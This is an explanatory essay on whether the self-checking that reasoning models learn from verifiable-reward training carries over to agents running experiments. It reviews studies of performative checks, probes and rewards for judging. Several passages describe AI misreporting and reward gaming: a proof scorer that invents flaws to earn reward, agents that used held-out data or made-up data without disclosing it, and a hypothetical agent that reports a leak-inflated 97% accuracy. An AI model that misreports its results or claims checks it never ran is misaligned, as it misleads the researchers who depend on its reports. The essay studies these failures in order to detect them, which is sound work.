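# Whether the checking that reasoning models learn in mathematics and code carries over to experimental work

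## What reasoning models learn to check, and what an experiment lacks

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length, in what is called a reasoning trace, before it gives its answer. Such models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming. In a typical trace, the model reaches a result, writes something like "wait, let me check that", recomputes a step, and sometimes drops the whole approach and tries another. Researchers call the re-checking self-verification and the switch to another approach backtracking. Both became common through a kind of training that needs problems whose answers a computer can grade.

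The same models also work as agents, using tools in repeated steps to write code, run it, read the output and decide what to do next. An agent can carry out and write up a whole experiment this way, and it will often state in the write-up that it checked its work. An open-ended experiment has no answer key like the one for a mathematics problem, because nobody knows the right result in advance. How far readers can trust the agent's statement therefore depends on whether the checking habit learned in mathematics and code still works without the conditions that produced it.

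### How the training works

The training method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). *Apriel-Reasoner* (Pardinas, Kamalloo and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an integral stage in building reasoning models and lists Qwen-3.5, Kimi K2 and OLMo 3 among the recent models that rely on it.

It runs as a loop. The model receives a question and writes several separate traces for it; Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used 16 per question. A verifier, the program that decides whether an answer is correct, then grades each trace. In mathematics it extracts the final answer and compares it with the reference answer. In programming it runs the code against test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek, the Chinese company behind the model, added a small formatting rule: the working and the answer had to stand in their proper places.) The algorithm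 then compares each trace with its own group:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Traces with a positive advantage become more likely and traces with a negative one less likely. Then the next questions come.

If 4 of the 16 traces end in the right answer, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right trace gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all 16 are right, or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the average, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

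No step in this loop grades a check. The widely used version of the algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives the whole trace a single advantage. *Right Answer, Wrong Tokens* (Lou, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that GRPO copies this advantage to every token, or word fragment, in the trace. Three of the four right traces may have had the answer at the first attempt and then added a re-check that changed nothing, while the fourth caught a real slip, yet all four re-checks get +1.7. One of the twelve wrong traces may contain a check that found a genuine mistake, but if the trace then makes a new slip in the last line, that check gets −0.6.

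Over many questions this evens out to some extent. Checks that catch mistakes turn wrong answers into right ones, so they should appear in rewarded traces more often than ineffective checks, and training should therefore favor them. This effect is weakest on questions the model mostly gets right on the first attempt, where an ineffective check gets the same reward as a useful one.

To measure how much faulty reasoning gets rewarded, Lou and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 mark local errors in a small model's rewarded traces during its first 50 training updates. The marked passages contained between 1,942 and 3,119 tokens, depending on the checkpoint, and the errors persisted throughout those updates. *Selective Successor Eligibility Traces for RLVR* (2026) also criticizes uniform credit, because it doesn't separate decisive steps from routine ones.

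This problem affects whole arguments as well as single steps. A model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or a lucky error, and Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report in *DeepSeekMath-V2* that models trained on final answers often declare wrong proofs valid, even obviously flawed ones. They ran into a version of the problem when they trained a model to score proofs. When the reward depended only on the score, the model could earn full reward by giving a bad proof the correct low score and inventing flaws to justify it.

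Some training recipes indirectly penalize useless checking. Pardinas and colleagues penalize traces that come close to the maximum length, and for correct traces the penalty is heavier on easy questions than on hard ones. Their model's traces were 30 to 50% shorter than those of the model they started from. But the penalty is based on length, so it discourages useful checks as well as useless ones.

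### Where the habit came from

Self-verification drew wide attention in January 2025 with DeepSeek-R1. Guo and colleagues trained a first version, R1-Zero, without worked examples of reasoning, rewarding only the final answer and the format. During training, its score on a 2024 American mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its reasoning traces grew longer, and it began to re-check its work and try alternative approaches. Three experts listed reflective words, such as "wait", "mistake", "verify" and "check", and the count of these words rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was almost absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became frequent after step 8,000.

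This is good evidence that the training changed how the model writes, but weaker evidence about checking, because the list also includes "but" and "however". Part of the rise may also be due to the traces getting much longer in the same period.

Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, asked why some models benefit from this training and others hardly do. They named four habits: verification, backtracking, subgoal setting (splitting a problem into smaller steps) and backward chaining (working back from the goal). They tested models on Countdown, a game where the player combines given numbers to hit a target. For example, the player can make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Two small models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started out equally poor at the game. After identical training, Qwen reached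 about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen had shown all four habits much more often than Llama before training.

They then gave Llama some examples of the habits before training it, and it caught up. Examples with wrong solutions worked just as well, as long as they showed the habits. Filler text of the same length did not help, so the gain did not come from longer output alone. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can only amplify behavior that already occurs in successful traces. R1-Zero's checking also seems to have built on existing behavior, since Guo and colleagues note that their starting model had been trained on a good deal of reasoning text.

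Two details matter for experiments. When Llama had seen examples of all four habits, training strengthened verification and backtracking and weakened the other two, and Gandhi and colleagues expect that the selection depends heavily on the task. And in Countdown the target stands in the question. Checking a candidate means doing one sum and comparing the result with a number the model already has, which is about as easy as checking gets. (Late in training Qwen even stopped writing its checks out and just tried one combination after another until one fitted, so a trace without the word "check" may still contain checking.)

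### An experiment with a leak

In an invented case, a research team asks an agent to build a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative, and to report how well the classifier does on reviews it has never seen. The agent has a training file and a test file of 4,000 reviews. To get more training data, it downloads a second public collection and merges it into the training file. That collection contains 3,600 of the 4,000 test reviews, with their labels.

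The classifier memorizes the leaked reviews. It labels 3,564 of those 3,600 correctly, but only 316 of the 400 new ones, or 79%. The agent reports the accuracy on all 4,000 reviews, which is 97% (3,880 correct).

The code runs without an error and passes all its unit tests, which are small automatic tests of individual functions. These passes are correct, since the program reads every row, every label is valid, and the scoring function counts correctly, but none of the tests checks where the rows came from.

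The agent could expose the leak with a few lines of code that compare the text of each test review with every training review, count the matches, and score the classifier again on the test reviews that have none. But nothing prompts the agent to write them. The leak produces no error message, and it raises the score, as everyone hoped. No verifier has the figure of 79% to check against, so none returns a 0 for 97%. Rereading the trace won't help either. In a mathematics problem the mistake is usually in the working, where a second look may find it, but here every line of the working may be sound because the fault is in a data file. Only a new measurement can show it.

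Rewarding the agent for the accuracy it reports would make leaks more likely. Within a group of 16 attempts, the runs with the leak would score above average, so training would reinforce them.

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, rank the checks available in different fields by how hard it is to pass them without being correct. Proof assistants, programs that accept a mathematical proof only if every step follows, come first, followed by executable tests, then physical measurements and simulators. Human expert judgment ranks well below these, and the model's own judgment comes last. The ranking applies to single claims, so one project can include claims at several levels. In the invented case, an executable test supports the claim that "the scoring function counts correctly", but only the agent's opinion supports the claim that "the classifier is 97%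 accurate on new reviews" until somebody compares the two files.

Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek avoided using a model as the judge for reasoning tasks because the model being trained learns to exploit such a judge. They call training on tasks without a reliable verifier an open challenge.

Faults of this kind occur in practice. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had nine agents write follow-up papers to existing scientific work. According to the grading, in 23 of the 135 submissions the agent had used held-out data during development, when it should have kept that data for the final test. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) looked for leaks in two automated research systems. One system showed none of the leaks the testers had defined in advance. The other scored its method on only part of the benchmark in one run and on data it had made up in another, and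 neither of the resulting papers disclosed this.

### Three parts of a check

"Checking" covers several steps that can come apart, and anyone with the agent's logs can look at them one at a time.

The agent first has to make a check that could fail. Suppose it looks for overlap by comparing the reviews' identification numbers instead of their texts. The second collection has its own numbering, so the comparison would find no overlap however many reviews the files shared. An outsider can test for this with a planted error, in this case a deliberate leak. If the check gives the same output with and without the leak, it could not have caught it.

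The agent then has to notice that the check failed. A line reading "3,600 matches" may appear among hundreds of others, and the agent may continue without taking it into account.

Finally, the agent has to remove the copied reviews, retrain the classifier and report the new figure, or at least withdraw the old one. It can also notice the overlap, mention it under "limitations", and leave 97% in the abstract. In mathematics training, a model that finds an error but keeps the wrong answer gets a reward of 0. The experiment has no such penalty for keeping the old figure.

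Bad checks are either lenient or performative. A lenient check is actually carried out, but it is too weak or too narrow to expose the error. The comparison of identification numbers is lenient because it would have caught copied rows only if they had kept their old numbers. A performative check appears in the text but has no influence on the answer or the report. For example, the agent writes that it has verified that there is no leakage when it has compared nothing, or when it would have written the same sentence whatever the comparison had printed.

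Lenient and performative checks lead to the same claim in the write-up. A better instruction, such as "compare the texts", can fix a lenient check, but an agent that checks performatively may respond by adding another reassuring sentence. There is some evidence of both. *First Try Matters* (2025) concludes from mathematics problems that a model's first candidate answer matters more than the reflection after it, and Lee and colleagues found lenient checking in 58 of the 64 research runs they inspected by hand.

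### What the answer could look like

The checking that models learn from RLVR might carry over to experiments intact. It might also weaken, so that agents run real checks that suit programming errors but miss errors of experimental design, or find a problem and don't fix it. Or it might become performative, so that agents still use the phrases of checking without actually checking their work. The leaked reviews can serve as a test. An experimenter plants the leak in only some runs. In another set of runs, the experimenter secretly replaces the result of the agent's check with its opposite and sees whether the report changes.

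| If checking… | With the leak planted, the agent… | With the check's output reversed, the report… |
|---|---|---|
| carries over | compares the texts, finds the copies and corrects the figure | changes |
| carries over in a weakened form | runs a comparison too narrow to find them, or finds them and keeps the 97% | often changes, unless the agent fails to act on what it finds |
| becomes performative | gives the same assurance as without the leak | stays the same |

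Testing an agent with one planted error is not enough, because it may recognize leaked test data from textbook descriptions and still miss a fault that no textbook describes. A good result also doesn't show that RLVR caused it unless the experimenter compares the same model before and after the training. The runs on clean data are just as necessary, because an agent that reported a leak every time would catch every planted one.

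## How to tell a working check from one that changes nothing

When a model re-checks an answer and keeps it, the check may be a working one that found no error, or it may be performative, meaning that the model would have kept a wrong answer too. The trace looks the same in both cases. Telling them apart requires seeing what the model does when the answer is wrong, and in most traces the answer being checked is right.

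Researchers have tried to distinguish working checks from ones that change nothing by methods such as counting changed answers in finished traces, altering the text of a check, and switching off parts of the network. Nearly all of this work uses mathematics problems, logic puzzles or multiple-choice questions, because an answer key lets researchers mark every answer the model considers while reasoning.

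### Counting changed answers

*First Try Matters* applied the simplest method to eight open models with 7 billion to 685 billion parameters, including Qwen3-8B, gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528 (the May 2025 version of R1). Each model wrote 3,427 traces on five mathematics test sets. Another language model marked every line that gave a candidate answer, and a program compared each candidate with the answer key.

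A reflection is the text between two successive candidate answers. It is confirmatory if the answer stays the same, right or wrong, and corrective if a wrong answer becomes right. More than 90% of the reflections were confirmatory, and the corrective share was mostly below 2%. The text after the first candidate answer made up 17 to 48% of a model's output but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

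Good checking also produces a high confirmatory share when there is little to correct, so a high share doesn't show that the checks hardly work. Suppose models A and B each solve 1,000 problems and re-check every answer once, without spoiling any right answers. Model A gets 950 right at the first attempt and repairs 20 of the 50 wrong answers on re-checking. Model B gets 500 right at the first attempt and repairs 20 of the 500 wrong ones. In both cases 2% of the re-checks are corrective, but model A repaired 40% of its errors and model B only 4%. Even a perfect checker could have corrected only 5% of model A's answers, and the other 95% of re-checks would still count as confirmatory.

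The more useful figure is the correction rate:

correction rate = wrong first answers that end up right ÷ all wrong first answers

*First Try Matters* reports that on Math500, a set of 500 fairly easy competition problems, 95.2% of DeepSeek-R1-0528's first answers and 98.4% of its final answers were right. That gives an estimated 24 wrong first answers and 8 wrong final ones, a net repair of 16. The traces contained 6.34 candidate answers on average, which makes about 2,670 reflections in all if each candidate after the first counts as one. The 16 net repairs equal 0.6% of the reflections and 67% of the wrong first answers.

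Here is the same calculation for all five test sets, with rounded counts:

| Test set | Reflections | Wrong first answers | Net repairs | Repairs per reflection | Correction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math500 | 2,670 | 24 | 16 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Olympiad Bench | 2,600 | 146 | 28 | 1.1% | 19% |
| AIME 2024 | 2,540 | 100 | 4 | 0.2% | 4% |
| AIME 2025 | 1,880 | 136 | 4 | 0.2% | 3% |
| AMC | 1,340 | 12 | −2 | below zero | below zero |

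The number of repairs is a net count, so an answer that changes from right to wrong cancels one that changes from wrong to right. On the AMC, an American school mathematics competition, the model lost slightly more correct answers than it gained.

The model repaired most of its few errors on easy problems but hardly any on the AIME, a much harder competition. One possible reason is that errors on easy problems are often slips, which a second look can catch. On a hard problem the whole approach may be wrong, and a re-check that repeats the approach will repeat the error. Such a re-check is lenient rather than performative, but we can't tell the two apart by counting answers.

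The 67% is also uncertain. People who inspected 426 of the extracted candidates judged about 94% of them correctly extracted. The error rate of about 6% is higher than the 4.8% of first answers that counted as wrong on Math500, so in some of the 16 repairs the first answer may already have been right and the extracting model may have misread it.

### Reading the checks that follow an answer

Counting corrections doesn't show what each one involved. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025) sorted the paragraphs of reasoning traces into 17 categories, such as making a deduction, monitoring earlier work or finding the cause of an error. Experts labeled 9,841 mathematical steps, and a language model labeled about 268,000 more. They also examined the "double-check" that DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ, a reasoning model from the Qwen family, often write after reaching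 an answer.

R1's double-checks corrected five wrong answers, but in all five cases they changed the format of the answer, not the mathematics. QwQ's double-checks corrected no wrong answers and made three right answers wrong.

The number of errors matters here too. In the mathematical collection, 173 of R1's traces ended in a wrong answer, so five corrections across all of them would mean a correction rate of about 3%. Most of those errors (121) were on past AIME problems, and the estimate above for the later version of R1 on the AIME was similar, at 3 to 4%. The two studies therefore agree better than the 67% on Math500 would suggest.

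Chen and colleagues also describe a check that worked. R1 had computed an area of 81 for a whole triangle, although the problem gave 288 as the area of one part. R1 noticed the contradiction, traced it to coordinates that applied only to the drawing, and started over. It had compared its result with a fact from outside the calculation and then identified the cause of the mismatch. Such diagnosis was rare, and most double-checks went through the earlier reasoning again.

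The team took 62 cases in which R1 or QwQ had failed to correct a wrong answer, cut each trace after that answer, and added instructions and examples for looking into causes, considering alternatives and changing strategy. With this help, the models corrected 43 of the 62, so they were evidently able to fix many errors that their ordinary double-check had missed. But because all 62 answers were wrong to begin with, the test can't show how many right answers the same instructions would have led the models to abandon, which also matters to someone who doesn't know which answers are wrong.

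### Following the model's commitment to its answer

A model may settle on an answer before it writes any candidate down, so even the first answer in its trace may not show when it settled. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tried to find when models settle on an answer, using nine open models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Three had been trained on R1's traces, and several others were ordinary chat models without special training in reasoning.

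The team used the logit lens, which converts a network's intermediate state into probabilities for the next word. At the end of each step they recorded the probability of the correct answer, and they treated the model as committed once this passed 30%. Averaged over the models and seven test sets, this measure and the written reasoning agreed on whether the model had reached the answer at only 62% of steps. In 58% of the roughly 168,000 mismatches, the probability had almost stopped changing while the written reasoning continued.

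The committed answer never changed during any of the 1,704 such steps examined in 314 traces. This result is not decisive, because Li and colleagues had selected these steps for having a signal that barely moved. A check that corrected a wrong answer would have moved the signal and been put in a different category. The steps are also not all checks, since any text qualifies if the signal stays flat.

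The signal can also miss the reasoning that leads to an answer, because the logit lens may detect only the answer word that is about to appear. In the paper's example, a problem about the minimum of an expression, the signal stayed at zero in the step where the model proved that the expression is at least 16. It jumped to 1 only in the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum is 16.

### Removing and altering checks

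Intervening in a reasoning trace gives stronger evidence of whether a check works than reading the trace does. The crudest intervention is to stop the model at its first answer. *First Try Matters* did this with Qwen3-8B, using a small detector to spot the answer, and average accuracy fell from 84.7% to 80.9%. On Math500, the error rate rose from 2.6% to 5.6%, so the text after the first answer had been preventing about half of the errors.

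In *Self-Verification Dilemma*, Long, Jiang and colleagues (2026) intervened earlier in the solution, at re-checks of intermediate results such as a derivative. GPT-5 classed about 85 to 95% of these re-checks in Qwen3-8B's traces as confirming the existing result. The team then built a system that detected the start of a re-check and inserted a sentence stating that the result needed no further checking. Suppressing every re-check this way lowered accuracy by 1.4 points for Qwen3-8B, 1.7 for QwQ-32B and 2.5 for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's output.

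Suppressing re-checks selectively hurt accuracy less. This version suppressed a re-check only if more than 80% of the 30 most similar cases in a library of 10,000 past re-checks had been unnecessary. Accuracy rose by about half a point for Qwen3-8B and QwQ-32B and fell by 0.9 points for the smallest model. Two of the five test sets have only 30 problems each, so changes of this size may be noise. Still, the pattern is consistent with many re-checks being unnecessary and a minority catching errors. The size of that minority is uncertain. GPT-5 had judged about 30% of the re-checks in the library necessary, compared with 5 to 15% in Qwen3-8B's traces, so the share seems to depend on which problems and passages were labeled.

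Li and colleagues also tested whether the text in their flat stretches mattered. When they replaced a flat step with text of equal length from a trace on another problem, accuracy changed by 0.2 points, indistinguishable from zero. The same replacement at other steps lowered accuracy by about 2 points. In a second test, they cut the trace at a flat step and had the model answer immediately. On two sets of logic puzzles, accuracy was about 8 points higher than when they cut one or two steps away. On Math500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where they cut made no measurable difference. The evidence for empty continuation is therefore stronger on short puzzles than on problems that need long calculation.

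A finer test leaves the check in place and changes its content. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, add a small number between −3 and 3 to the figures in a step, then have the model answer at once and measure how probable its original final answer still is. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered as well:

necessity = probability with the original step − probability with the altered step, earlier steps intact

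sufficiency = the same difference, earlier steps altered

score = (|necessity| + |sufficiency|) ÷ 2

The second condition, in which the earlier working is faulty, is needed because a good check of a right answer may look useless. If the earlier working is sound, altering a check that confirms a correct result might lower the probability of the answer only from 0.99 to 0.98, a necessity of 0.01. If the earlier working is faulty, the probability of the right answer might be 0.40 with the original check and only 0.10 with the altered one, a sufficiency of 0.30. The score is the average of the two, 0.155, so the check clearly influences the answer. If all the differences are close to zero, the model would have given its answer with nearly the same confidence whatever the check contained. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less.

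By this measure, decorative steps are common. On a set of competition problems, they made up nearly 60% of the steps of Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, which has roughly a trillion parameters, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. These shares cover all kinds of steps. More of the decorative steps are calculations than checks, but some are checks. In one trace, a model calculates the side of an octagon as 4.14 inches, writes that it will compute the value "more accurately", and gets 4.14 again. Every sentence of this check scores below 0.005. In another trace, a model checks a trigonometric simplification, and altering the numbers in the check changes its confidence in the answer by less than one part in a hundred billion.

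The most telling cases are those where the trace contains a correct check after altered working, but the model still gives the wrong answer. Zhao and colleagues tried to make the models use these neglected checks. They took the average difference in internal state between high-scoring and low-scoring steps and added it to the model's state while it processed the check. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of the cases.

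The method measures only the direct influence of a step, because the model has to answer immediately. If it could continue reasoning as usual, it might write "wait" and recompute when an altered check contradicts the earlier working. Some steps with low scores may therefore be useful because they prompt later ones. The team describes the score as approximate and focused on mathematics.

### Looking inside the network

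Probes give more direct evidence of a model's computation than its written answers do. A probe is a small classifier trained here to predict the model's final answer from the network's internal activity. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes on DeepSeek-R1-0528 and GPT-OSS-120B. They compared the probes' predictions with those of a separate language model that saw only the text written so far, and with the answers the two models gave when forced to stop early.

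The result depended on the difficulty of the questions. On MMLU-Redux, a collection of mostly factual multiple-choice questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, long before the text revealed it. When R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, the probe could read its answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began, yet R1 then went through all four options three times. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, predictions from the probe and from the text improved together. For R1, the gap between their rates of improvement was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so it shrank by only about half on the harder questions.

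Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident and the text doesn't show it. A check can fit this definition and still be capable of changing the answer. A chemist who is sure of a result, for example, may repeat the measurement and would still change her mind if it came out differently. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary from Goodfire, where most of the team works, adds that if only accuracy counts, it may be rational for a model to keep reasoning even when it is confident. The summary also rejects the interpretation that the models are being deceptive.

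The same data offer some evidence that backtracking is genuine. In 215 of 522 R1 traces on MMLU-Redux, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. In these traces, 2.0% of steps were reconsiderations, sudden realizations or backtracking, compared with 4.5% in the rest. If the models wrote such passages regardless of their confidence, the two rates should be similar.

A factor of about two is much weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that these moments occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The link is also unreliable within a single trace. For R1 on MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were twice as common in the ten steps after a marked shift in the probe's prediction as elsewhere, but this pattern disappeared on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the written reconsideration tended to come before the shift, and the results changed with the length of the window.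 The link can still be convincing in individual traces. On a question about Python syntax, R1 first leaned towards the answer that fits Python 2, then noted at step 38 that the question concerned Python 3. Its written answer and the probe's prediction changed at about the same time.

Probes show that information about the answer is present in the network, but not that a particular check would have responded to an error. Researchers have to interfere with the mechanism to show that, as Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) did with a small model in *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown, the game of combining numbers to reach a target, with DeepSeek's recipe for R1-Zero. The model learned to list its attempts and mark each one as working or not.

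Attention heads are the components that let a network draw on earlier words. Researchers found 33, out of 576, that attended to the target number in the question when the model reached that number in its working. They then switched these heads off on 300 problems that the model had solved. In nearly every case, the model still produced the right combination but marked it as wrong and kept searching. Switching off just three of the heads had almost the same effect. This is about the clearest evidence of a working check in a language model, because the verdict depends on an identifiable comparison and determines whether the search ends.

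The mechanism was more complicated in a more general model, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. With 351 attention heads switched off, it usually rejected the right combination at first, then wrote something like "wait, that works" and accepted it. It apparently had other ways to reach the same verdict. The comparison in Countdown also needs a target number. The team expects checks based on general knowledge to use similar internal states, but says it is less obvious where in the network they would appear.

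### Newer models and a baseline for experiments

These studies all use open models. Probing a model or switching off its attention heads requires access to its internals, and Chen and colleagues chose open models because their reasoning traces are available unaltered. The studies therefore don't cover the strongest commercial systems.

The best evidence on 2026 models comes from the altered-step tests by Zhao and colleagues, whose updated study includes Kimi-K2.6, Qwen3.6-35B and Nemotron3-Super. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, but Kimi-K2.6 had more than the much smaller Nemotron3-Super. Li and colleagues found that flat stretches made up 75% of Qwen3.5-9B's mismatches, the highest share of any model they tested. More hopefully, Chen and colleagues repeated their analysis on MiniMax-M2, a later model than R1 and QwQ, and found its self-monitoring more effective. The counts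 of changed answers in *First Try Matters* and by Long and colleagues, like the probe results, are still based on models from 2025.

Performative checks thus occur even in mathematics and question answering, where models can train against an answer key, so finding them in an agent's experiments would not by itself show that the checking habit had failed to carry over. Suppose an experimenter reverses the output of an agent's test for leaked data, and the agent's report stays the same in a third of the runs. If the same model also ignores a third of the altered checks in its mathematics, the habit has carried over along with its faults. If it ignores only 5% of them in mathematics, part of the habit has not carried over.

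The comparison also has to account for difficulty. The same version of R1 corrected about two-thirds of its wrong first answers on Math500 but about 3% on AIME 2025, and both are mathematics benchmarks. A low correction rate in experiments could therefore be due to the lack of answer keys, or just to errors that are hard to find. To separate the two, an experimenter would need to plant errors about as hard to find as the mathematical ones.

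## Whether learning to solve problems also teaches checking

RLVR rewards a model for right answers, and a model can get more of them by making fewer mistakes, without getting better at catching mistakes. Researchers can test checking separately by showing a model a problem with a finished solution and asking whether the solution is correct. If the model does better at this after training only on solving problems, the training has also taught it some checking.

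### Training the same model to solve or to judge

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this comparison in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, using three Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They trained two copies of each model for 1,000 steps on the same competition problems, with the same algorithm (GRPO) and batch size. They rewarded one copy in the usual way, for correct final answers.

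The other copy received no reward for solving problems. At each step it wrote solutions to a batch of problems, and a program compared them with the answer key. The model then received a problem along with one of its own solutions and had to say whether the solution was correct. It received the reward if its verdict agreed with the program's.

A model's solutions are mostly wrong early in training and mostly right later, so a judge could collect most of the rewards by always giving the same verdict. To prevent this, the team filled each batch with equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. They also dropped problems that the model had failed on every attempt.

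Finally, the models judged solutions written by another model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on R1's output. The table gives the share of correct verdicts:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve | After training to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen, Wang and colleagues conclude that getting better at solving does not make a model correspondingly better at judging. The results for the two smaller models support this conclusion, but those for the 7B model don't. Training the 7B model to solve raised its judging score by 4.4 points, only 0.6 points less than training it to judge. Averaged over the three models, training to solve changed judging scores by almost zero, but that average combines a loss of 4.6 points with a gain of 4.4. The effect looks unreliable rather than absent,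 though some of the variation may be noise, since the table gives no margins of error.

The way models check may explain the 7B result. According to *S²R* (2025), models asked to verify a solution tend to solve the problem again and compare answers. A model that checks this way gets better at checking as it gets better at solving. After training to solve, the 7B model got 38.9% of the test problems right, against 28.5% and 20.2% for the two smaller models. A weak solver's second answer is often wrong too, so a mismatch is little evidence that the first answer was wrong.

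In *Trust, But Verify* (Liu, Liang and colleagues, 2025), which used Qwen2.5 models of the same three sizes, training to solve problems made the largest model worse at judging solutions, although it should have benefited most if that were the whole explanation. Average judging accuracy rose from 20.2% to 26.8% at 1.5B and from 25.3% to 35.8% at 3B, but fell from 50.5% to 46.6% at 7B. These models started without chat training and judged their own solutions instead of another model's, so the two studies don't strictly contradict each other. Together, though, they give little reason to expect that a model trained to solve problems will also learn to judge solutions.

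### Judges that approve almost everything

Most of the scores Liu and colleagues report for models without judging practice are below 50%, which looks worse than tossing a coin. The explanation is probably that the models approve too much. If a model gets 12% of its answers right and then approves all of them, its judging accuracy is also 12%. Here are the figures for their 7B model after training to solve:

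| Test set | Own solutions that were right | Judging accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.5% | 75.9% |
| AMC 2023 | 51.3% | 56.5% |
| Olympiad Bench | 36.7% | 41.6% |
| Minerva Math | 34.2% | 37.3% |
| AIME 2024 | 12.1% | 21.7% |

In every row, judging accuracy is only slightly higher than the share of correct solutions, so the model did little better than it would have by approving every solution. The two smaller models show the same pattern.

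One of the paper's examples shows such an approval. The problem asks for the smallest multiple of 30 that uses only the digits 0 and 2. The 7B model trained to solve problems gives the answer 222 and then writes "Let's verify". It confirms that 222 is divisible by 2 because it is even, and by 3 because its digits add up to 6. Both statements are true, but a multiple of 30 must also end in 0, and the right answer is 2220. The check is lenient because it tests only the conditions already in the model's reasoning.

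*Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (Yu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) suggests why rewards for final answers could make a judge lenient. The team trained tiny networks, with 1 to 16 million parameters, on multiplication and Sudoku. Each network marked its own steps as right or wrong and retried the ones it had marked wrong. A program checked whether each step was actually right, so the team could count the right steps that the network rejected and the wrong steps that it accepted. After reinforcement learning on multiplication, the networks rejected fewer right steps but accepted more wrong ones.

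Their explanation is that rejecting a right step uses up part of a limited budget. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the network gets each one right with probability 0.8. A strict checker rejects 25% of right steps and accepts 10% of wrong ones, while a lenient checker rejects 5% and accepts 40%. With unlimited retries, the chance of a right final answer is:

strict: (0.8 × 0.75 ÷ (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.10))¹⁰ = 72%

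lenient: (0.8 × 0.95 ÷ (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.40))¹⁰ = 37%

If the network can attempt only twelve steps, including rejected ones, it reaches the right answer 8% of the time with the strict checker and 26% with the lenient one. Training on final answers therefore favors the lenient checker under that limit. Yu and colleagues leave open whether the result holds for language models, but training runs for reasoning models also limit the length of a trace, so their explanation applies to a common condition.

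Checks can also fail by rejecting too much. In *SIEVE*, Kim asked six small models from the Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families (2 to 31 billion parameters) to check their own answers to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Self-checking improved none of the models, and it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's accuracy by 15.5 percentage points. For the larger models, the change was too small to distinguish from zero.

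A self-check can lower accuracy only by making the model give up right answers, and the model has many of those on easy problems. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 problems right and checking makes 5% of those answers wrong, it must correct 45 of the 100 wrong answers to break even. Kim's result shows that telling a small model to check its work can lower its accuracy. It doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR, because Kim prompted the models and did not train them.

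A stronger judge did not solve the problem either. When Kim used Gemini 3 Flash Preview to check the answers, it accepted up to 89.5% of the wrong answers from a Gemma model. (Wrong answers are scarce on such easy problems, and some may reflect mistakes in the answer key.)

### Rewarding the verdict

Several teams have tried to teach judging directly. In RISE, a method from Liu and colleagues, the model writes solutions to 1,024 problems at each training step and then judges 128 of them. For each one, it writes a critique and a score, and it earns a reward if the score matches the one from the answer key. Each update trains the model on solving and judging together.

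RISE raised average judging accuracy to 74.5% for the 1.5B model, 74.3% for the 3B model and 69.2% for the 7B model. These are large gains over models trained only to solve problems, but part of the improvement may come from learning to say "wrong" more often. On AIME 2024, the 7B model judged 75.0% of its solutions correctly, but 87.5% of them were wrong, so rejecting every solution would have scored higher. Giving every solution in a test set the same verdict, whichever was correct more often for that set, would have averaged about 69.4%, slightly more than the 7B model. The evidence that RISE teaches models to tell right solutions from wrong ones comes mainly from MATH500 and the AMC problems, where it beat the best fixed verdict by about 9 and 17 points respectively.

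Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers*, designed a reward that makes fixed verdicts less attractive. It depends on how many of the model's solutions to the same problem were right:

reward for approving a right solution = 2 × number of wrong solutions ÷ group size

reward for rejecting a wrong solution = 2 × number of right solutions ÷ group size

Wrong verdicts earn nothing. If six of eight solutions are right, approving a right one earns 0.5 and rejecting a wrong one earns 1.5. A judge that approves all eight or rejects all eight earns 3, while a perfect judge earns 6. With a plain reward of 1 per correct verdict, approving everything would earn 6 of a possible 8. The judging tasks also came only from recent training steps, so that the model practiced on the kinds of mistakes it was still making.

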